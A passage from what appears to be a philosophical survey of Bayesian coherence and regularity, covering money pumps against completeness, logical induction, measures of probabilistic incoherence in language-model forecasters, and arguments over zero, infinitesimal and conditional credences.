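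The crucial assumption is completeness, which requires that for any two options, an agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album may do neither. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer it. If she still has no preference after the dollar is added, she has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and no utility function represents her preferences.

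The standard argument against such gaps is a money pump, a series of trades that leaves the agent worse off by her own standards. Suppose she has the egg and a dollar. She doesn't prefer them to the album, so she may swap them for it, and then swap the album for the egg alone, which leaves her with the same egg and a dollar less. But her preferences don't require her to make both trades. Thornley suggests a policy of never choosing an option if she prefers one she has already turned down. Under this policy, she would keep the album. The policy protects her from every money pump for Completeness, without making her act against a preference, provided that her strict preferences are transitive, she knows what trades are coming, and she can reason backwards from them.

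One commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* called the title plainly wrong and wanted a stronger case against Completeness. The disagreement is partly about what counts as a coherence theorem, since the known results do qualify on a looser definition. On either definition, Thornley is right that the money pump gives little reason to expect complete preferences in an agent that can remember what it has turned down. Developers might still train complete preferences into an AI system for other reasons.

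An older objection by the AI researcher Rohin Shah, listed on the AI Alignment Forum's *Coherence Arguments* page, is that coherence arguments don't entail goal-directed behaviour. Any behaviour maximizes some utility function over complete histories of the world. For example, a robot that only twitches maximizes the function that gives 1 to the history with exactly those twitches and 0 to every other. So the fact that an agent maximizes some utility function is no evidence that it has a dangerous goal, unless we also restrict what the utilities can be about.

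Hájek's parody suggests a separate worry about AI, though he doesn't state it himself. Even if a system's choices fitted expected utility theory over ordinary outcomes such as money, the system might not contain credences and utilities that an engineer could find and edit. This matters less to someone who only wants to predict its choices, because if those choices fit the theory in every situation, a system that seeks power is just as dangerous whatever goes on inside it.

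### Reasoners with limited time

Ideal agents see every logical consequence of their beliefs, but no physical computer can. Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If φ is true, "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, so the laws of probability require an agent to be at least as confident of φ as she is that 1 + 1 = 2. A perfectly coherent agent therefore can't be unsure about φ while she works it out.

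Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, weakened the Dutch book requirement to allow for such doubts. They treat a reasoner's credences as prices in a market that opens every day. A share in φ pays $1 if φ is true, and the reasoner will buy or sell it at the current price. The prices need not be coherent on any given day, and traders may make some money from them. The weaker requirement is roughly that no trader can make unlimited profits over time while risking only a finite amount and using a strategy computable in polynomial time.

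Garrabrant and colleagues gave an algorithm that meets the requirement and proved that its credences become coherent in the limit. It learns useful patterns long before that. For instance, if no efficient method predicts the distant digits of π, it comes to give about 10% to the claim that any given one is 7. They call the algorithm "ultimately impractical" because it wastes computing power and the guarantees may take very long to apply. They defend the requirement partly by pointing to the many desirable properties that follow from it, which is closer to Hájek's case for probabilism than to an argument based on the threat of losing money.

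### Measuring incoherence in language models

When an agent can't be perfectly coherent, it is useful to measure how incoherent it is. One measure is the size of its guaranteed loss. The forecaster loses 10 cents, while someone with credences of 0.2 and 0.79 would lose only one cent on the same pair of bets.

Daniel Paleka and colleagues refined this idea in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024). They treat a model's probabilities as the opening prices of an automated market maker, which changes its prices as customers trade, and calculate the largest profit that a customer can guarantee. Moving the price of a claim from q to r earns ln(r/q) dollars if the claim is true and ln((1 − r)/(1 − q)) if it is false. For credence x in a claim and y in its negation, the best guaranteed profit is

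−2 ln(√(x(1 − y)) + √((1 − x)y)).

This measure is zero when x + y = 1. The forecaster's credences of 0.2 and 0.7 give about 0.013, just above the threshold of 0.01 at which a model fails the check. The measure is stricter near 0 and 1, so credences of 0.01 and 0.95 give about 0.016, even though their sum of 0.96 is closer to 1 than the forecaster's 0.9.

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven recent models on the law of total probability, which follows from the axioms and the definition of conditional probability. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.6 to a news source being careful, 0.9 to its report being true if the source is careful, and 0.5 to the report being true if the source is careless. The model should then give the report a probability of 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74. Potash asked for each probability in a separate conversation so that no answer could influence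 another. He then measured the gap between the direct answer and the calculated one in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). In this example, a direct answer of 0.65 would leave a gap of 0.43. Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.

Potash also put some questions in three different wordings. This separates random variation from gaps that persist however the question is phrased.

| Model | Average gap | Persistent gap | Variation with wording | Reasoning tokens per answer |
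|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.53 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 1,100 |

The persistent gap can exceed the average one because it is calculated from a subset of the questions and gives more weight to large errors. Gemini and GLM have the same average gap, but GLM's errors mostly scatter around zero, so averaging several answers would reduce them, while Gemini's would largely remain. All seven models did well when the records stated every number needed for a simple calculation. The largest gaps appeared when the models had to combine several linked claims from verbal evidence. Longer reasoning was not associated with greater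 coherence.

Within each model, larger gaps went with larger errors, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. This is partly automatic, since two answers that disagree can't both be right. Users can still treat a large gap as a warning sign, and they can check for one without knowing the truth. Potash did this work because the AI safety organisation LawZero had proposed training a predictor with an objective that penalizes this kind of inconsistency.

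It is less clear which number, if any, is a language model's credence. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, used 160 text-classification items, each with three possible labels, to test whether a model's probabilities for "the label is X" and "the label is not X" added up to 1. When they used the probabilities that Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, assigned to "yes" and "no" as the first word of its answer, the sums were off by 0.293 on average. In 196 of 480 pairs, this method gave more weight to "no" for both the statement and its negation. When they asked the same model to write out the probabilities, the sums were off by 0.122. For Jev, a model built to return probabilities instead of text, they were off by 0.064, about five times what random variation between repeated calls would produce.

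Li and colleagues conclude that a language model has no single probability for an answer. One might also infer from Eriksson and Hájek's argument that neither number has to be a credence, just as a betting price doesn't have to be one. Treating credence as primitive doesn't settle which number an engineer should trust. But some of the practical danger remains whether or not the model believes anything. If a company's software flags a claim whenever the model's number passes a threshold, the number works like a betting price, and the outcome can depend on whether someone phrased the question with a "not".

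## The dart: possible events with probability zero

A forecaster with credence 0 in rain and 1 in no rain obeys the probability axioms, even if she can see clouds and admits that it might rain. Many Bayesians want to rule out such credences. Regularity rules them out by strengthening the axiom P(X) ≥ 0 to P(X) > 0 whenever X is possible. Coherence and regularity together are called strict coherence, and its supporters include Rudolf Carnap, Abner Shimony, David Lewis and Brian Skyrms. In *Staying Regular?*, Hájek gives ten reasons to care about regularity before he rejects it.

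Regularity would link probability to possibility, since probability 0 would mean that something is impossible and probability 1 that it is necessary. It would also add to coherence, which permits almost any opinion. But the reason that matters most for an agent who learns concerns conditionalization. If P(A) = 0, then P(A and B) = 0 too, because "A and B" can't be more probable than A. So P(A given B) = 0 / P(B) = 0 for any B with positive probability. However many wet umbrellas the forecaster expected she might see, seeing them leaves her credence in rain at zero. Lewis complained that such an agent "would stubbornly refuse to believe some propositions no matter what the evidence". (Logical inductors avoid this trap, since their credence in a claim doesn't converge to zero unless their axioms refute it.)

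### Bets that can lose but never win

Shimony gave a betting argument for strict coherence in 1955. It uses a semi-Dutch book, a set of bets that the agent considers acceptable and on which she can lose but can't win. If a forecaster has credence 0 in rain, her fair price for a bet that pays $1 if it rains is $0, so she is willing to give the bet away. If it rains she loses $1, and if it stays dry she gains nothing.

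An agent can be open to a semi-Dutch book even if none of her credences is zero. *The Dutch Book Argument for Regularity* (2018) considers someone whose only credences are in a proposition and in its conjunction with another. Suppose she has credence 0.5 in rain and 0.5 in "rain and heat", which together imply a probability of zero for rain without heat. She will sell a $10 bet on rain for $5 and buy a $10 bet on "rain and heat" for $5. She loses $10 if it rains without heat and breaks even otherwise.

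Easwaran (2014), in *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences*, replies that these arguments need a stronger premise than the Dutch book argument does. Suppose agents accept only bets that are strictly better than fair. A customer can offer the incoherent forecaster one cent more than her price for each of her two bets, paying 92 cents in all, and she still loses 8 cents for certain. But the semi-Dutch book disappears, because at any price above $0 the seller of the bet on rain gains if it stays dry. Shimony's argument therefore depends on what the seller does at exactly her fair price, where she can look beyond the expected value and see that she can only lose.

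Strict coherence also conflicts with conditionalization, the rule that made zeros look dangerous. An agent who conditionalizes on E ends up with credence 1 in E and 0 in not-E. Once the forecaster has learned that it rained yesterday, her fair price for a bet that it didn't is $0, although it is still logically possible that yesterday was dry. Lewis avoided this problem by applying regularity only to an agent's initial credences, before she has any evidence. Richard Jeffrey proposed an alternative to conditionalization in which experience can raise a credence to a value below 1. One can also keep conditionalization and say that what the agent has ruled out is no longer possible in the relevant sense.

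### Which sense of "possible"?

Hájek rejects the version of regularity that requires positive credence in everything logically possible. "Clinton is the number 17" is logically consistent, but anyone can see that it is false and may give it credence 0. The probability axioms aren't logical truths, so this version would oddly require positive credence that they are false.

Lewis's version of regularity covers everything metaphysically possible, meaning true in some possible world. One possibility is that no thinking thing exists. An agent with positive credence in this would pay for a bet on it, but she could never collect the winnings because she wouldn't exist if it were true. Hájek holds that she may at least give this possibility credence 0, even before she has learned anything.

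Hájek finds more promise in a third version, which covers only live possibilities. On one reading, these are the propositions compatible with what the agent believes, and on another, the ones she isn't certain are false. This version allows for conditionalization, provided that evidence removes live possibilities as well as lowering credences to zero. But he argues that it too fails on any reasonable reading of "live".

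### Too many points for the real numbers

In this thought experiment, someone throws a dart with an infinitely fine tip at random at the line from 0 to 1, so that the probability of its landing in any interval is the interval's length. The dart could land on any point. But the point 1/2 lies inside intervals of length 1/10, 1/100, 1/1,000 and so on. Landing on 1/2 can't be more probable than landing in any of these intervals, and the only non-negative real number that low is 0.

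Even if the points have unequal probabilities, most of them must have probability zero. At most n points can each have probability 1/n or more, because the probabilities of n + 1 such points would add up to more than 1. So at most one point has probability 1, at most two have 1/2 or more, at most three have 1/3 or more, and so on. Every point with a positive probability is counted at some step. There are therefore only countably many such points, which means that we could number them first, second, third and so on. Georg Cantor proved that the line has more points than that, so the rest must have probability zero.

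An agent who considers only countably many points can escape this argument by giving them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. But if there are infinitely many, she can't give them all the same positive probability, since enough equal positive real numbers add up to more than 1.

Real darts have blunt tips, but Easwaran suggests a more realistic case, a physical constant that scientists have measured only approximately. For any n, a scientist can divide the remaining range into n intervals that she considers equally likely, so no exact value gets more than 1/n. She could set aside some credence for a few especially simple values, but not for every value in the range. Pruss (2021), in *A Classical Way Forward for the Regularity and Normalization Problems*, argues that darts and infinite coin tosses don't come up in scientific practice, and that real-valued probabilities can preserve "enough"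 regularity for the cases that do. That may satisfy a working scientist, but it doesn't save regularity as a norm for every rational agent, because one possible agent who reasonably takes the dart seriously is a counterexample.

### Infinitesimals and the arms race

Lewis and Skyrms replied in 1980 that credences need not be real numbers and can be infinitesimal, meaning greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number. In the 1960s Abraham Robinson had shown how to add infinitesimals to the real numbers while keeping the ordinary rules of arithmetic. One way is to start with all the truths about real numbers that can be stated in a certain formal language, and add that some new number c is above 0 but below 1, below 1/2, below 1/3 and so on. Any finite selection of these statements can be true together, because c could be a very small real number. The compactness theorem of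 logic then guarantees a number system in which all of them are true, which makes c infinitesimal. Allen Bernstein and Frank Wattenberg used such numbers, called hyperreals, to give every landing point of a fair dart a positive probability.

Infinitesimal credences are of limited help to an agent who learns from evidence. If her credence in A is an infinitesimal ε and she learns something that had probability 0.001, her new credence in A is at most ε / 0.001 = 1,000ε, which is still infinitesimal. Easwaran points out that she could come to believe A only by learning something that also had an infinitesimal credence.

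Hájek also objects that Bernstein and Wattenberg dealt with only one set of possibilities. He describes an "arms race" in which the defender of regularity adds infinitesimals and the opponent responds by throwing a dart at the hyperreal numbers from 0 to 1. Each point lies in intervals of every infinitesimal length, so its probability must be smaller than every positive hyperreal, which makes it zero again.

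Pruss (2012), in *Cardinality and Bayesian Regularity*, gave an early version of a theorem that the enemy can always win if the friend has to choose the numbers first. Hofweber (2014), in *Cardinality Arguments Against Regular Probability Measures*, explains the proof. He arranges the possibilities in an order where every group of them has a first member, and for each possibility he considers the proposition that one of the earlier ones is true. Each proposition includes everything in any earlier one and something more. Under regularity the extra part has a positive probability, so the later proposition is more probable. The propositions therefore all need different probabilities, which is impossible if there are more possibilities than numbers. The proof doesn't assume that the possibilities are equally likely.

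Hofweber accepts the theorem but denies that we must choose the numbers before we know the possibilities. We count finite collections with the natural numbers and use other numbers for infinite ones, and no set of numbers measures every collection. Likewise, for any set of possibilities there are enough hyperreals to give each one a positive probability, and these probabilities can match any given real-valued ones to within an infinitesimal. Hájek replies that this departs from Kolmogorov, whose axioms fix the numbers in advance, and asks what the additivity axiom would look like. Hofweber notes that finite additivity can stay unchanged.

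Vieri Benci, Leon Horsten and Sylvia Wenmackers proposed a stronger rule in *Non-Archimedean Probability* (2013). In their theory, the probability of a set is a kind of limit of its share in larger and larger finite collections of outcomes. In a fair lottery over 1, 2, 3 and so on, each ticket has probability 1/α, where α is an infinite number. But the theory doesn't fix every probability. Among the first n tickets, half are even if n is even, and slightly fewer than half if n is odd. The probability of an even ticket can therefore be 1/2 or infinitesimally less, and nothing about the lottery determines which.

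These replies answer the cardinality argument, at least if the agent's live possibilities form a set, which Hájek doubts. They leave open what would make one infinitesimal rather than another someone's actual credence, and Easwaran argues that nothing could. The proof that hyperreals exist needs some form of the Axiom of Choice, which lets mathematicians pick a member from each of infinitely many sets without a rule for picking. Easwaran thinks it implausible that the relation between a person's physical state and her credences depends on such an axiom. If it doesn't, and if real numbers describe the physical world completely, then she has no hyperreal credences in ordinary propositions. A defender of regularity could dispute the physics or the philosophy of mind, but saving regularity would be a strange reason to do so.

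### Symmetry

Adding more numbers doesn't help against arguments from symmetry. Timothy Williamson (2007) imagined a fair coin that someone tosses every second forever, and a second fair coin whose tosses start one second later. Let a be the probability that the first coin always lands heads, and b the probability that the second does. The two sequences differ only in when they start, so it seems that a = b. But the second coin's tosses also happen at the same times as all of the first coin's tosses after its first, so b should equal the probability that those later tosses all land heads. That probability is 2a, because leaving out one fair toss doubles the probability of getting all heads. So a = 2a, which means a = 0.

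Howson (2017), in *Regularity and infinitely tossed coins*, replies that regularity survives because the argument against it relies on a mistaken assumption about shifting the sequence. He holds that a shift by one toss can change the probability of an infinite run of heads, even though each toss is as fair as before.

A fair spinner makes that answer harder to accept. The points at 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on radians around its dial are all distinct, because π is irrational. If we rotate this set by one radian, we get the same set without its first point. Regularity implies that the spinner is less likely to stop on the rotated set, although rotating a set shouldn't change its probability if the spinner is fair. A defender of regularity can accept the infinitesimal difference, but regularity was attractive partly because it matched our judgments of relative likelihood, and here it conflicts with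 one.

Infinitesimals also cause a problem for learning from evidence. Pruss adapted an example by Lester Dubins, roughly as follows. A fair coin determines how a machine picks a number. On heads, the machine picks 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, 3 with probability 1/8 and so on. On tails, every number has the same infinitesimal probability ε. If the machine picks 3, an agent who conditionalizes will have credence (1/8) / (1/8 + ε) in heads, which is infinitely close to 1. The same happens for every other number. So she knows in advance that she will become almost certain of heads, even though her credence in heads is now 1/2. Howson (2018) replies in *Repelling a prussian charge with a solution to a paradox of dubins* that the argument relies on conditionalization. But a defender of infinitesimals who gives up conditionalization here weakens Lewis's complaint about stubbornness,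 which also relied on it.

### Possibilities with no credence at all

An agent can also violate regularity by having a credence gap, a proposition to which she assigns no credence. Hájek distinguishes three ways an agent can recognise a possibility: she can include it in her set of possibilities, assign it some probability, or assign it a positive probability. Regularity requires that a possibility recognised in one of these ways be recognised in all three. The dart's landing on 1/2 is recognised in the first two ways but has probability zero, while a credence gap is recognised only in the first.

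The dart also produces gaps. Suppose we bend the line into a circle and group together any points whose distance apart is a rational fraction of the circumference. We then form a set V by picking one point from each group. If we rotate V by every rational fraction of a turn, we get countably many copies that cover the circle without overlapping. A fair dart should be equally likely to land in each copy. If that probability is 0, the total is 0, and if it is positive, the total is infinite. The total should be 1, so V can't have a probability. Mathematicians call such sets non-measurable.

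The argument assumes that probabilities add up over countably many exclusive events, and picking the points requires the Axiom of Choice. A defender of regularity can't simply reject that axiom, because Pruss (2014), in *Regular probability comparisons imply the Banach–Tarski paradox*, proved that the existence of anything like regular probabilities implies a weak version of the axiom. That version is strong enough to prove that one ball can be split into pieces that form two balls, each the same size as the original.

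Isaac Levi, Wolfgang Spohn and others hold that a person deciding what to do can't assign probabilities to her own options, because she must regard the choice as free, although an onlooker can. This is controversial, but Hájek needs only the weaker claim that she may rationally leave these gaps in her probabilities.

### What zeros do to learning

Suppose an agent gives credence 0 to the dart's landing on 1/2, then learns that it landed there. Her credence should now be 1. But the ratio formula for conditional probability gives 0/0, which is undefined, so conditionalization does not give her a new credence. The usual definition of independence also has a problem. It counts A and B as independent if P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B). Since 0 = 0 × 0, the dart's landing on 1/2 is independent of itself, though no evidence could be more relevant to whether it landed there. If she instead has a credence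 gap for this event, neither formula can be applied.

Hájek (2003) concludes that the ratio formula is not an adequate analysis of conditional probability, and that conditional probability is the more fundamental notion. He follows Karl Popper and Alfréd Rényi, who took it as primitive and gave axioms for it directly. One of the axioms is

P(A and B given C) = P(A given B and C) × P(B given C).

When B has positive probability, this yields the ratio formula. When B has probability 0, the equation can become 0 = P(A given B) × 0, so P(A given B) can take any value from 0 to 1. An agent can therefore have credence 1 that the dart landed on 1/2 given that it did, and credence 1/2 that it landed there given that it landed on either 1/2 or 1/4. If we instead define A as independent of B when P(A given B) = P(A), landing on 1/2 is no longer independent of itself.

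A credence of zero then need not be permanent. Easwaran argues that this answers the charge of stubbornness. If propositions with credence 0 can be evidence, an agent can use them to raise other credences from 0. If they can never be evidence, because nobody can observe an infinitely precise location, then it isn't stubborn to go on disbelieving them. Rescorla (2024), in *Bayesian defeat of certainties*, similarly points out that an agent can lose certainties by conditionalizing on a proposition of probability zero, though he prefers another of Kolmogorov's accounts of conditional probability to Popper's.

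The forecaster with credence 0 in rain is still making a mistake, even if regularity is false as a general norm. She gives seeing wet umbrellas a positive probability, so her credence in rain stays at 0 after she sees them.

### What zeros do to choice

Someone offers the agent a free ticket that pays $1 million if the dart lands on 1/2. The ticket's expected utility is the utility of $1 million multiplied by 0, the same as that of having no ticket. But the ticket can't leave her worse off and might make her rich. Hájek says she should take it, and counts the case as a counterexample to the usual interpretation of expected utility theory. An infinitesimal credence would give the right answer, since the ticket would then have a small positive expected utility.

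A tie-breaking rule would do the same. Easwaran suggests that when two options have the same expected utility, an agent can prefer one if it might do better than the other and can't do worse. Higher expected utility still makes an option better, but equal expected utilities no longer make options equally good. This dominance rule doesn't settle every tie, however. If one ticket pays a prize if the dart lands on 1/2, and another pays the same prize if it lands on 1/4 or 3/4, neither dominates the other, but the second seems better. Primitive conditional probabilities can help here. Given that the dart landed on one of those three points, the second ticket has a 2/3 chance of winning and the first has a 1/3 chance.

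Accepting regularity creates a different problem for decision theory. Hájek, in *Is Strict Coherence Coherent?*, argued that regularity conflicts with the Bayesian account of rational action. The Pasadena game, which he and Harris Nover described in 2004, shows how such a conflict can arise. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If this takes n tosses, the player wins 2ⁿ/n units of utility when n is odd and loses that amount when n is even. Multiplying each result by its probability, 1/2ⁿ, gives the series

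1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …

The series approaches about 0.69 when its terms are added in this order. In other orders it can approach any number, and nothing about the game makes one order correct, so the game has no expected utility. Suppose an agent can't rule out that ordering a coffee will lead to her playing the game. Regularity requires her to give this a positive credence, so ordering the coffee has no expected utility either. The same is true of her other options. She could avoid this by denying that utilities can be unlimited, but that adds an assumption about value rather than belief.

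### Ranking events that tie at zero

The dart's landing on 1/2 seems more likely than a contradiction, even if both have probability 0. This may be the intuition behind regularity. Easwaran thinks that it rests on a "numerical fallacy", the assumption that a single number must represent everything about how likely something is for an agent. He offers two ways to rank events without infinitesimals:

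- B is more likely than A if P(B) > P(A), or if B includes every possibility in A and some others.
- B is more likely than A if P(B given A or B) > P(A given A or B).

Both put landing on 1/2 above a contradiction. On the second, the two conditional probabilities are 1 and 0.

*Primitive Conditional Probabilities, Subset Relations and Comparative Regularity* (Thong, 2023) gives a case that both proposals get wrong. A fair dart is as likely to land between 0.1 and 0.2 as between 0.8 and 0.9, endpoints included. Suppose the point 0.2 is removed from the first interval. If every possible event is more likely than an impossible one, the shortened interval must be less likely than the original, and so less likely than the second interval. But the shortened interval and the second interval both have probability 0.1, neither contains the other, and each has probability 1/2 given that the dart landed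 in one of them. A similar proposal by Bruno de Finetti, which ignores whatever the two events have in common, fails for the same reason.

Easwaran could reply, as he does for Williamson's coins, that the two original intervals are incomparable, not equally likely. That would be an odd claim about intervals of equal length when the dart is fair. DiBella (2022), in *Fair Infinite Lotteries, Qualitative Probability, and Regularity*, had already constructed a ranking that meets all of Thong's conditions, so the conditions are consistent. The difficulty is deriving such a ranking from real-valued credences.

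Later results suggest that no better formula will work. Pruss (2025) proved in *The impossibility of generating comparative probabilities from primitive conditional probabilities* that, under some plausible assumptions, conditional probabilities don't contain enough information to determine a satisfactory ranking. Pruss is concerned with objective probability, but Thong (2025) reaches a related result for rational credences in *Not staying regular?*. Suppose that credences are real numbers, and that an agent's credences and the relations between sets together determine which events she finds more likely. Then at least one of two other plausible claims is false. The first is that a higher conditional credence makes an event more likely for her, and the second is that two particular rankings of a lottery over the natural numbers are both rational.

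A supporter of real-valued credences can fall back on a partial account, which Thong himself suggested in 2023. On this account, a higher conditional credence would be sufficient but not necessary for one event to be more likely than another. Landing on 1/2 would still be more likely than a contradiction, but the credences would not settle how the two intervals compare.
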